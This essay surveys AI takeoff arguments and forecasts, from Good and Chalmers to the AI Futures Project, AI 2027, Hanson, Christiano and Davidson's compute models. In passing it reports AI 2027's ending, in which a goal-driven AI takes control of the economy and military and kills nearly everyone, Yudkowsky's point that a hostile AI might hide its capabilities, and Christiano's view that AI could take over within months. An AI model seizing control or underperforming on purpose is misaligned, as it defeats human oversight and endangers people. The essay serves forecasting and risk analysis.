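# AI takeoff scenarios: the steps they depend on and how likely each step is

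## What a takeoff scenario is and how it divides into steps

An AI takeoff is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about whether such a period will come, whether it would last months or decades, and what would drive it. In many accounts, the main driver is AI systems that can do the work of AI researchers. These systems help build their successors, which can do that work even better. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion is the stronger case, in which the loop makes progress keep accelerating. A takeoff scenario is a detailed account of how the whole period might unfold.

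Recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement broadly enough to include a loop in which humans still do almost all the work, or one whose gains quickly fade. By this definition it has already begun, since AI helps write the code for new AI systems. But if AI doubled the speed of research and the speed then stayed doubled, ten years of progress would take five, and there would be no explosion. Ord also points out that recent mathematical models often track how efficiently AI software uses computing power. In those models, the amount of AI labour explodes, which is different from intelligence exploding.

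### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

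Good's scenario has two steps. Someone builds the machine, and the machine then designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and so on. Good only implies the repetition, as Ord notes, and much of the later dispute is about whether it would happen.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes more of Good's passage, including his proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" and his guess that it would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. The passage touches on when a takeoff starts, how fast it goes and whether it ends badly, three questions that people still confuse with one another. Good was wrong about the date, but that doesn't affect whether he was right about the explosion or the need for docility.

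### When, how fast and how it ends

A forecast date is useful only if the forecaster says which event it refers to. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists half a dozen events that people mean by AI "timelines". They include the arrival of a system with a particular capability, an effect in the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the course of events, and a visible takeover by AI. He adds that recursive self-improvement has no single starting point.

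The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI, handles this by fixing milestones. Three of them matter most here.

- An Automated Coder is AI for which the leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is the wording of Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI for which a company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put it.
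- Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The first two definitions compare a company that has only AI with one that has only people, though no real company has to choose between them. A firm whose AI writes most of its code may still not have reached the first milestone if the engineers who direct and check that AI are worth more to the firm than the AI is.

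The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines these milestones more exactly. An Automated Coder must match the company's whole human coding staff while using at most 5 percent of its computing power. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also have "research taste", which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Its taste must equal that of a staff in which every researcher is as good as the best one. A superintelligence must exceed the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional.

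With such milestones, forecasters can estimate when a takeoff starts separately from how fast it goes. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, put his median date for the Automated Coder at mid-2032. He gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within one year of it and a 60 percent chance that it would follow within three. The start date and speed may still be correlated, but the direction is not obvious. In the project's model, an early start tends to go with a fast takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, was unsure that this is right, because a later takeoff would begin with far more chips already in place.

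How a takeoff ends is a separate question from how fast it happens. A fast takeoff could turn out well if alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, proves easy. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, observes that people might then even prefer an early takeoff to a late one. Ord argues that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research or society's ability to respond, and that it would widen the front-runner's lead over a rival a few months behind. This is a reason to think speed raises the risk, but someone can accept it and still expect a fast takeoff to end well.

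### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's passage into an explicit argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels: AI, at least as intelligent as an average human; AI+, more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and AI++, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The last is his definition of superintelligence, and it looks like a much higher bar than the AI Futures Project's. In paraphrase, the argument runs:

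1. Before long, AI will exist.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

It follows that AI++ will exist before too long. Chalmers chose cautious time limits, centuries for "before long" and decades for "soon after". He also qualifies every line with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, and his examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention.

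Chalmers gives two main arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people can in principle emulate it. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should manage it faster. Whether the second premise holds depends on the method that produces AI. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but people can't simply adjust it to produce geniuses, and a more faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer than the brain. Chalmers thought machine learning was different because people can usually improve a learning algorithm that works. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so the second premise is easier to accept now than it was in 2010.

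The third premise is Good's explosion. Chalmers thinks its weak point is the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose instead that each gain is half the one before, so that a 10 percent gain is followed by 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every generation would improve on the last, but the total gain would never be much more than 21 percent. The thesis would also fail if intelligence has a ceiling, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. Chalmers replies that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of AI, over enough generations to reach superintelligence.

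When the argument is set out this way, an opponent has to say which premise is false. Someone who is unsure about the argument can put a probability on each of the last two premises, since both have the form "if this, then that".

### Conditional probability and the chain rule

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. The chance that a randomly chosen adult can drive a lorry is small; the chance given that the adult is a lorry driver is close to 1. The chain rule gives the probability that several things all happen:

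P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Chalmers gave a probability only for the arrival of human-level AI, which he put at somewhat over one half before 2100. To illustrate the calculation, we can use 0.6 for that step and made-up probabilities for the other two: 0.9 that AI+ follows if AI arrives, and 0.5 that AI++ follows if AI+ does. The probability of the whole chain is then 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27.

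The other 0.73 covers three outcomes, depending on which step fails. Human-level AI may not arrive in the period (0.40), it may arrive and stall at the human level (0.06), or AI may pass the best humans without going far beyond them (0.27). People who all say that they "do not expect superintelligence" may therefore expect quite different outcomes.

In the same calculation, becoming certain of the second premise would raise the answer only from 0.27 to 0.30, while becoming certain of the third would double it to 0.54. A premise is called a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would change their conclusion. For anyone with these numbers, the third premise is a far better candidate for a crux than the second.

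The rule is exact, even when the steps influence one another, as long as each number is conditional on all the steps before it. People often supply numbers that aren't, and the product can then be badly wrong. The result also holds only under the conditions the whole argument assumes. The 0.27 assumes no defeaters, such as a war or a ban that stops the process. If there were a one-third chance of such a defeater, and the other numbers stayed the same in its absence, the probability of getting superintelligence by this route would drop to 0.18. Current forecasts are conditional in the same way. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A reader who expects a slowdown can accept this forecast and still expect a later date.

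### Scenarios, forecasts and plausibility

A scenario describes one path. A forecast assigns a probability to an outcome, or a range of probabilities to dates. To call something plausible is only to judge it likely enough to plan for, without giving it a probability.

Climate science has distinguished scenarios from forecasts for some time. The IPCC (2023), the United Nations body that assesses research on climate change, describes scenarios as plausible accounts of the future built on consistent assumptions, and as "neither predictions nor forecasts". They show what would follow from given developments and actions. Convergence Analysis treats a scenario as a set of parameters, each fixed at some value. Common parameters include timelines, takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. In one study that the group reviews, Kilian and colleagues listed 14 parameters, which yield more than 15 million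 distinct scenarios. Any fully specified path is therefore improbable, including the one that turns out to be true, so the fact that a detailed scenario will not happen exactly as written is not a strong objection to it.

Much of the public confusion about takeoff comes from reading a scenario as a forecast. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes in detail an intelligence explosion in 2027. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of its co-authors on Astral Codex Ten, called the scenario roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning there was about a four-in-five chance that events would go more slowly. Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year, was 2027, but his median, the date by which he gave even odds, was already 2028. Newspapers later compared the old mode with a new median and reported the difference as a change of mind. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying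 how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected this error. The group's forecasters had moved their dates back, but by less than the comparison implied.

The mode and median of a distribution differ when it is lopsided, as AI forecasts usually are. Lifland's December 2025 forecast had a median of 2032, with the 10th percentile five years earlier, in 2027, and the 90th percentile 53 years later, in 2085.

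Planners can use a plausible scenario without knowing its exact probability. Mowshowitz calls it a realistic possibility, "although unlikely", that humanity passes a point of no return during 2027. He concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, and also if it fails when the crucial events come later. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, and claims only that it is plausible enough to aim for.

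### The five steps

Chalmers's premises settle the logic but leave several present-day disputes bundled together. It is more useful to divide the path from current AI to a transformed world into five steps, each conditional on those before it:

1. Automation: AI takes over the work of AI research.
2. Returns: progress outpaces the rising difficulty of making more of it.
3. Compute: a limited supply of chips does not stop the acceleration.
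4. Power: AI's capability becomes power in the world.
5. Non-intervention: nobody halts the process.

The automation step roughly matches Chalmers's first two premises, but it concerns one job rather than intelligence in general. The returns step is his proportionality thesis. His argument has no separate premise for compute, though he remarks in a note that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there. The power step corresponds to his warning that people care about an explosion because of particular abilities, such as doing science or taking over the world, and that it is a separate question whether each of these grows along with the ability to design AI. The non-intervention step covers disinclination and active prevention. It is listed last, although a government or a company could intervene at any stage.

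Scenarios differ in which of these steps they depend on, and how much. An explosion driven by software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed, requires AI to do nearly all of the research and returns high enough for better algorithms and data alone to sustain the loop. A gradual takeoff can happen with weaker returns because new chips and money keep coming from outside the loop, but it takes longer, which gives people more time to intervene. A scenario in which AI seizes control of the world depends heavily on the fourth step, which hardly matters for predicting when AI will outdo the best researchers. All five steps could hold even if the AI does just what its developers intended, so any scenario that ends badly needs a further premise about what the AI, or the people who control it, would do with the power.

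## The case for an explosion driven by software alone

A software intelligence explosion is an intelligence explosion that needs no new chips. People who expect one focus on software because its feedback loop is faster. A company can use a better algorithm to train its next system almost at once, but a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity. Most expect it to take months or a few years to get from automated research to superintelligence, though in an older version of the view it could take days.

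### Yudkowsky and Bostrom's fast takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence, defended the older version in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to become far more capable than anything around it within weeks or hours. The best-known statement of this view is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) describes the book as a package of arguments that Yudkowsky and others had made for years.

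Bostrom treated the speed at which an AI system improves as the effort and skill that go into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. Once the AI itself supplies most of the effort, every gain in its ability also adds to the effort and skill going into the next improvement, and progress accelerates unless the difficulty rises as fast. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it took months or years.

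The loop doesn't have to be that quick, and it doesn't have to happen in only one place. For a single project to leave the rest of the world behind in days or months, the older view needs three more premises:

- There is a sharp threshold. Yudkowsky pointed out that a human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same design, yet humans can do vastly more. An AI might likewise lack one crucial insight, acquire it, and jump from well below human ability to well above it.
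- There is spare hardware. If the missing piece is an insight, computers may already be powerful enough to run the finished AI many times over, or very fast, on the day somebody finds it.
- There is one leader. The project that crosses the threshold first is far enough ahead that nobody else crosses it before the takeoff is over.

If the threshold is not sharp, rivals can copy each advance along the way. The AI has to wait for more chips if there is no spare hardware.

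### The same chips, millions of researchers

The current version of the argument starts with a company that already owns and heavily uses a huge number of chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what happens once AI can do every task in AI software research, from choosing a question to training the next system.

The workforce would grow abruptly, because training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Chips that could train a leading system in early 2025 could then probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. Eth and Davidson expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. They cautioned that the first AI able to do the work might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which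 case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. They expected efficiency gains to remove this handicap soon afterwards.

They estimate that the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a system can do with a given amount of computing power, was already doubling about every six months with humans doing the research. This is roughly midway between two measurements for language models. The computing power needed to train a model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, and the cost of running a model of a given standard halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021. They suggest, as a rough figure, that efficiency might double every month or two with the enlarged workforce.

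That would be a large jump in speed, but not yet an explosion. Efficiency gains let the same chips run more AI researchers, but each new gain is harder to find than the last. Suppose efficiency doubles, which doubles the workforce. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research, the larger workforce finishes it in three-quarters of the time, and progress accelerates. If it takes three times as much research, the next doubling takes 50% longer, and progress slows. Eth and Davidson compare the past growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers, and conclude that the feedback is probably strong enough for progress to accelerate.

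They examine two obstacles in detail. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments the AI researchers can run, and training each new generation of AI could take months. They argue that better algorithms ease both problems because experiments and training runs then need less computing power, so progress in software can itself shorten the delays.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) reports two estimates by Davidson, both conditional on AI having fully automated AI research. His 2023 takeoff model gave a 65 percent chance that software improvements alone would then sustain runaway progress. In work he was about to publish in 2025, he gave a 50 percent chance that three years of normal AI progress would fit into one. The second estimate is for a different event, with a definite size and speed, so the lower figure does not show that he became more sceptical.

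### *AI 2027* as a chain

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of argument into a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind it. Lifland, a co-author, retells the plot in episode 50 of *AXRP* (2026), a podcast on AI risk. In early 2026, OpenBrain's software progress is 1.5 times as fast with AI as it would be with humans alone. A year later, AI has almost taken over coding, and China steals the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. An intelligence explosion follows later in 2027.

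By then there are signs that the AI has goals of its own, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, the AI gains effective control of the economy and the armed forces, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other they pause for a few months, switch to a safer way of building AI, and succeed. Lifland says the authors tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but could not make the politics of a longer delay realistic.

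Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* models the explosion itself in a separate calculation. It assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that the computing power used for training does not grow. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help, and how many times faster they would get there with it.

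| Gap | Time for humans alone: median (80% range) | Speed-up, start to end of gap | Median date of crossing | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no gap at all | 5 to 25 | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superhuman researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
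| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | April 2028 | December 2027 |

The medians add up to well over a century of human research, which the forecast fits into thirteen months. The arithmetic is simple. If humans alone would need H years, and the speed-up grows exponentially from a to b as the work advances, the crossing takes

(H / a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a) years.

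For the middle gap, this gives 19/25 × 0.9/2.30, or about 0.3 years, which matches the median from the authors' simulation. The estimate depends on H, a and b.

**Coder to researcher.** At the superhuman coder milestone, the company could use 5 percent of its computing power to run thirty times as many coding agents as it has human researchers, each finishing tasks thirty times as fast as its best coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this would speed up coding about a hundredfold but software progress only fivefold, because people would still have to wait for experiments and decide which to run next. Most of the fivefold gain would come from wasting less computing power. The company could give all its chips to the most urgent project, run smaller experiments, and stop faulty ones as soon as a problem appears.

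The four-year estimate allows for several possibilities. The coder might already be a superhuman researcher (15 percent). It might need only training on new tasks, which could take no more computing power than the old ones (25 percent) or much more (30 percent). Or research might require a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from less data (30 percent). The guess for that last case is about five years, because AI research has overcome similar barriers in years rather than decades.

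**Researcher to superintelligent researcher.** Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a 25-fold speed-up when AI does all the research. They first multiplied guesses for each separate benefit and got 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. They relied instead on small surveys. The median answer from six AI safety researchers was that a tenth of the computing power would leave them working at 60 percent of their speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent for leading companies, whose work needs more computing power. They then reasoned that researchers who think thirty times faster, with no more chips, would make progress about seven times faster. They raised that figure for extra copies and higher skill and lowered it for a lack of diversity among the copies, which gave 26. Another method, based on interviews with five current or former employees of leading companies, gave 24.

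The 19 years come from a rule about diminishing returns. The calculation assumes that it takes ten years of research to produce an AI as good as a company's median researcher, and five more to match its best. The superintelligent researcher is defined as twice as far above the best as the best is above the median, on a logarithmic scale. Total research grows by a factor of 1.5 over the smaller gap, from 10 years to 15, so it must grow by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25 over the larger one, from 15 years to about 34, a difference of 19 years. If matching the best researcher took ten more years instead of five, the same rule would give 60 years instead of 19. An error of a factor of two in one step therefore becomes an error of a factor of about three in the next.

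**Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence.** The AI has to become as good at everything else as it is at AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect much of its skill to transfer, so they count general ability as only about half a jump, measured against the previous one. They add roughly one more jump because the AI is now compared with a whole profession rather than one company. This step has the least evidence behind it, and the upper end of their range is a million years of human research, which they themselves think is too high.

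The forecasters conclude that AI would "most likely" go from superhuman coder to superintelligence within a year, though their median is slightly longer. Their 80 percent range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, which leaves at least one chance in ten that software alone would not produce it this century. Outside forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave longer medians of 0.55 years instead of 0.3 from coder to researcher, and one year instead of 0.3 for the next step.

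### Why better judgement matters more than more code

A common objection to speed-ups in the hundreds is that some part of research will be hard to automate and will limit how fast the rest can go. By this argument, if a task takes 10 percent of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, research can never go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this assumes a fixed mix of tasks. An AI that chose much better experiments would make more progress from each one, even if each took as long to run as before.

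The case for an explosion now depends mainly on research taste. Lifland recalls on AXRP that in the group's newer model, unlimited coding labour alone would speed up software progress perhaps fifteenfold before the supply of computing power for experiments limited further gains. Better taste eases that limit, because a researcher with five times better taste gets five times as much from the same chips.

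The evidence that taste can improve so much comes from differences among people. Eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind estimated that a company whose researchers were all as good as its best would progress 6.25 times as fast as one whose researchers were all at the median. They attributed a factor of about 3.25 to taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign that ability levels off near the top of the human range, and infer that there is a lot of room above it. The inference is reasonable, but the speed-ups of 250 and 2,000 depend on it, while the speed-up of 25 is at least based on surveys. Kokotajlo and Lifland call their reasoning about the eventual ceiling "highly speculative".

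### Which of the older premises survive

Both versions require that the feedback loop speed up progress more than rising difficulty slows it, and that AI can improve far beyond human ability. Both also assume that skill at improving AI gives AI other skills, or at least lets it acquire them quickly.

*AI 2027* mostly drops the earlier premise of a sharp threshold. AI helps with research well before it can do all of it, and the speed-up grows gradually, from 1.5 times to 5 and then 25. But *AI 2027* keeps some of that premise by giving a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

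Yudkowsky and Bostrom thought of spare hardware as computing power that the world had built for other purposes and that a new AI could exploit. There is no comparable idle stock now, because leading companies use vast numbers of chips to train AI and run experiments. The newer argument requires only that the chips that trained a system can run a huge number of copies of it, which follows from how AI companies work today.

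Nobody has to start far ahead, either. OpenBrain's lead is only months, and the theft of its weights narrows it. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that if American companies trained a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe and perhaps the weights. But, as Ord argues, a short lead would grow during an explosion. At a 25-fold speed-up, a company does as much research in three months as humans alone would do in about six years. The explosion might therefore produce the decisive lead that the older argument assumed.

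The view is easier to defend without these premises, but it now requires a company's AI to find better algorithms without a growing supply of chips for experiments. The AI also has to pass through several stages, and progress could stall at any of them. The older scenario could avoid both problems by supposing that one insight was enough.

### What its defenders forecast now

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the forecasting model it had published alongside *AI 2027*, and its forecast for the full automation of coding moved about three to five years later. Lifland explains on AXRP that much of the change came from correcting a mistake. In the old model, if AI made researchers twice as productive, software improved twice as fast as before. But the easier discoveries are used up by then, so the same effort produces less progress. The mistake made the forecast date for the superhuman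 coder too early. It did not affect the takeoff calculation, which compares people with and without AI at the same stage of progress.

Progress was also slower than the story predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65 percent as fast as they had predicted. They raised that figure to about 75 percent in July. At the 65 percent pace, the takeoff that the story places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

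In November 2026 they reversed direction. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this part of the story five months ahead of schedule. In August even the most aggressive of their forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an acceleration by November, and had put even odds on a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. METR's estimate was the biggest single reason for their new forecast of one in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. (The Superhuman AI Researcher in these forecasts does not have to be thirty times faster and thirty times more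 numerous than human researchers, as its 2025 namesake did.)

Others who take the scenario seriously are somewhat less sure. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent, though without a slowdown he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

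The new evidence supports some steps much more than others. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied AI's contribution to AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often accept that AI will automate that research. But they doubt that an AI that can do this research could quickly become expert in everything else, because that may require data that is slow to collect outside AI companies. METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds. A measurement now supports the speed-up near the start of the 2025 chain, but the estimate for the final gap, 95 years of human work, still depends on Kokotajlo and Lifland's judgement about how well skills transfer.

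The forecasters do not want the condition of their forecast to be met. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible and that the United States should then seek an international agreement with China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland would resume development only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

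## The case for a gradual takeoff driven by chips and the economy

The software-only argument is about a single company with a fixed stock of chips. Many people who also expect AI to transform the world think this leaves out most of what will drive the change. They expect AI to improve continuously, with weaker systems having large effects before stronger ones arrive. They also expect progress to come from new chips, new factories and money from a growing economy, as well as better algorithms.

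### Hanson's many small improvements

Hanson argued for a gradual takeoff in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. The company keeps its main improvements secret and uses them to make its own tool developers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work, and why a self-improving AI project should be any more believable than UberTool.

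His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without having become radically productive. Hanson doubted that even a look at modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

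Hanson therefore expected growth to come from many firms that buy from and copy one another. Suppliers share in the gains of the firms that depend on them, and rivals catch up when information leaks. He accepted that one competitor could pull far ahead if success depended on a few crucial choices, or if early wins made later ones easier. Yudkowsky agreed with these factors but added another, which was how quickly a competitor can use its output in its own next round of work. He thought that this factor and the advantage from early wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

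Hanson still expected drastic change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later statement in which he expects the world economy to go through a transition lasting about a decade, sometime in the next few centuries. After that, it might double every few months, compared with about every fifteen years now. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, which now looks unlikely because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. His argument about small improvements doesn't depend on that prediction.

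### Christiano's argument and test

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* is the best-known version of the argument. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he argues that people who can build something impressive could usually have built a slightly worse but still valuable version a little earlier. Slightly weaker AI should therefore arrive before AI that could transform the economy outright, and companies will use it. The world will have changed a great deal by the time superintelligence arrives.

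Christiano applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. Before anyone has AI that is great at improving AI, someone will have AI that is mediocre at it. The mediocre AI will already have sped up research by the time the better one arrives. He agrees that self-improvement leads to runaway growth but sees no reason for a sudden jump at the start.

He also proposed a test that counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles over a single year. Output now grows about 3 percent a year and takes roughly 25 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would mean growth several times faster than today's.

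AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applied a general form of the test to history by looking for times when output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. The only cases it found were before 3000 BC, so the Industrial Revolution fits Christiano's pattern. This somewhat supports his view, although estimates of ancient output are rough and there have been very few large changes in the growth rate.

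Yudkowsky replied that some inventions have no useful weaker version. A nuclear bomb either works or it doesn't, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane was the first that could fly at all, not a larger version of one that almost could. He also cited his comparison of chimpanzees with humans. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology, so a small change could produce a huge gain in it. AI companies, he argued, do look for useful abilities and will take easy gains as they find them. Yudkowsky countered that evolution selected humans for tasks such as chipping handaxes, not for building nuclear plants, and that the resulting brains turned out to be general enough for both. The Astral Codex Ten post concludes that the comparison deserves little weight.

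Yudkowsky's other objections weaken Christiano's test more than the argument behind it. Regulators might keep useful AI, such as self-driving cars, out of the economy for years, and an AI with hostile aims might pretend to be weaker than it is. In both cases, AI could improve smoothly while economic output hardly changed, and Christiano's test would miss the improvement because it measures only AI's impact on the world. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* avoid this problem by separating how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast its impact grows.

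He never ruled out the alternative. At the time of his debate with Yudkowsky, he gave about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

### Davidson's 2023 model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) quantifies the gradual view by estimating how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them. The 20 percent starting point is somewhat arbitrary. Davidson thought that a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, might reach 5 percent, and that by 50 percent AI might already have transformed the economy.

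The model measures progress by "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power used to train an AI system with the quality of the algorithms:

effective compute = software quality × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess was that the final system would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. He then estimated how quickly developers would close this gap.

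A simple calculation, assuming no help from AI and average growth of about 0.5 powers of ten a year, gave 4 / 0.5 = 8 years to grow by four powers of ten. A more careful treatment of human investment, with more of the likely obstacles, raised the estimate to twelve years. Davidson then let AI speed up software research, chip research and economic growth as it automated more tasks, which cut the estimate to five years. When he ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, the median was about three years, with an 80 percent range from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

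In the model, takeoff also tends to be faster if AI is easier to build, because the gap is smaller and the largest training runs still use only a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins. Developers can then close much of the gap by giving those runs a larger share, without waiting for new chips.

The three years mainly cover the approach to human-level AI. Davidson expected the next stage, from AI that matches human professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks to superintelligence, to take less than a year. By then, AI would have increased the effort going into software research more than tenfold. His gradual takeoff therefore ends about as quickly as the one in *AI 2027*. The two accounts differ more over how much of the economy AI will have changed beforehand.

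The model leaves out shortages of training data and delays in deploying AI, and it assumes that existing methods can reach human level with enough effective compute. Its median date for full automation of cognitive tasks was 2043, much later than the AI Futures Project now expects. Its main contribution was to show that a takeoff with no sudden jump in capability could still take only a few years.

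### Three feedback loops

AI can contribute to its own progress in three ways, and they work at different speeds.

- **Software.** This is the fastest loop, because better algorithms work on existing chips. In 2023 Davidson took software efficiency to be doubling about once a year, half the pace that he and Eth estimated in 2025.
- **Chip design.** AI helps design chips that do more calculations per dollar. The gain applies only to chips made afterwards, and a new design usually takes a couple of years to reach mass production.
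- **Chip production.** AI, and the money it earns, helps to build more chip factories, the machines inside them and the power stations to run the chips. This is the slowest loop, because a chip factory takes several years to build and equip.

Davidson modelled the first two loops directly and represented chip supply through spending on chips. The loops reinforce one another. If software becomes twice as efficient while the number of chips doubles, effective compute quadruples. AI could also shorten the slower loops by improving designs and planning construction, though builders would still have to pour concrete and install machines.

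### Why automating the economy may matter more than automating research

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both formerly of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, put even more weight on the wider economy. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025) summarises an interview in which they discuss very rapid economic growth from AI but doubt an intelligence explosion is plausible. They stress the need for more hardware and for complementary innovations, the other advances a new technology needs before it is useful.

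Proponents of a gradual takeoff argue that research is only one kind of work. If AI did all the research while people did everything else, new designs would still have to wait for people to test, build and use them. If AI could do most jobs, the economy could expand its workforce by making more chips, and the extra output would pay for more chips still. Growth could then accelerate without any dramatic discovery. By Davidson's figures, workers receive about half of the world's roughly $100 trillion of yearly output, so automating a fifth of their work would be worth about $10 trillion a year. The world spends only a few percent of its output on research, although research is worth more than it costs because other people can use the results.

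Epoch AI's discussion of the economics of AI gives another reason to doubt that automated research would be enough. A company may invest in an innovation only if a patent or trade secret will protect it from competition for a while. If new inventions replaced old ones too quickly, the company might not recover its costs, even with plentiful AI researchers.

None of this refutes the argument for a software intelligence explosion, in which a company uses better algorithms itself and needs no customers for them. Broad automation could matter more for economic growth even if automated research determines when AI surpasses the best human experts.

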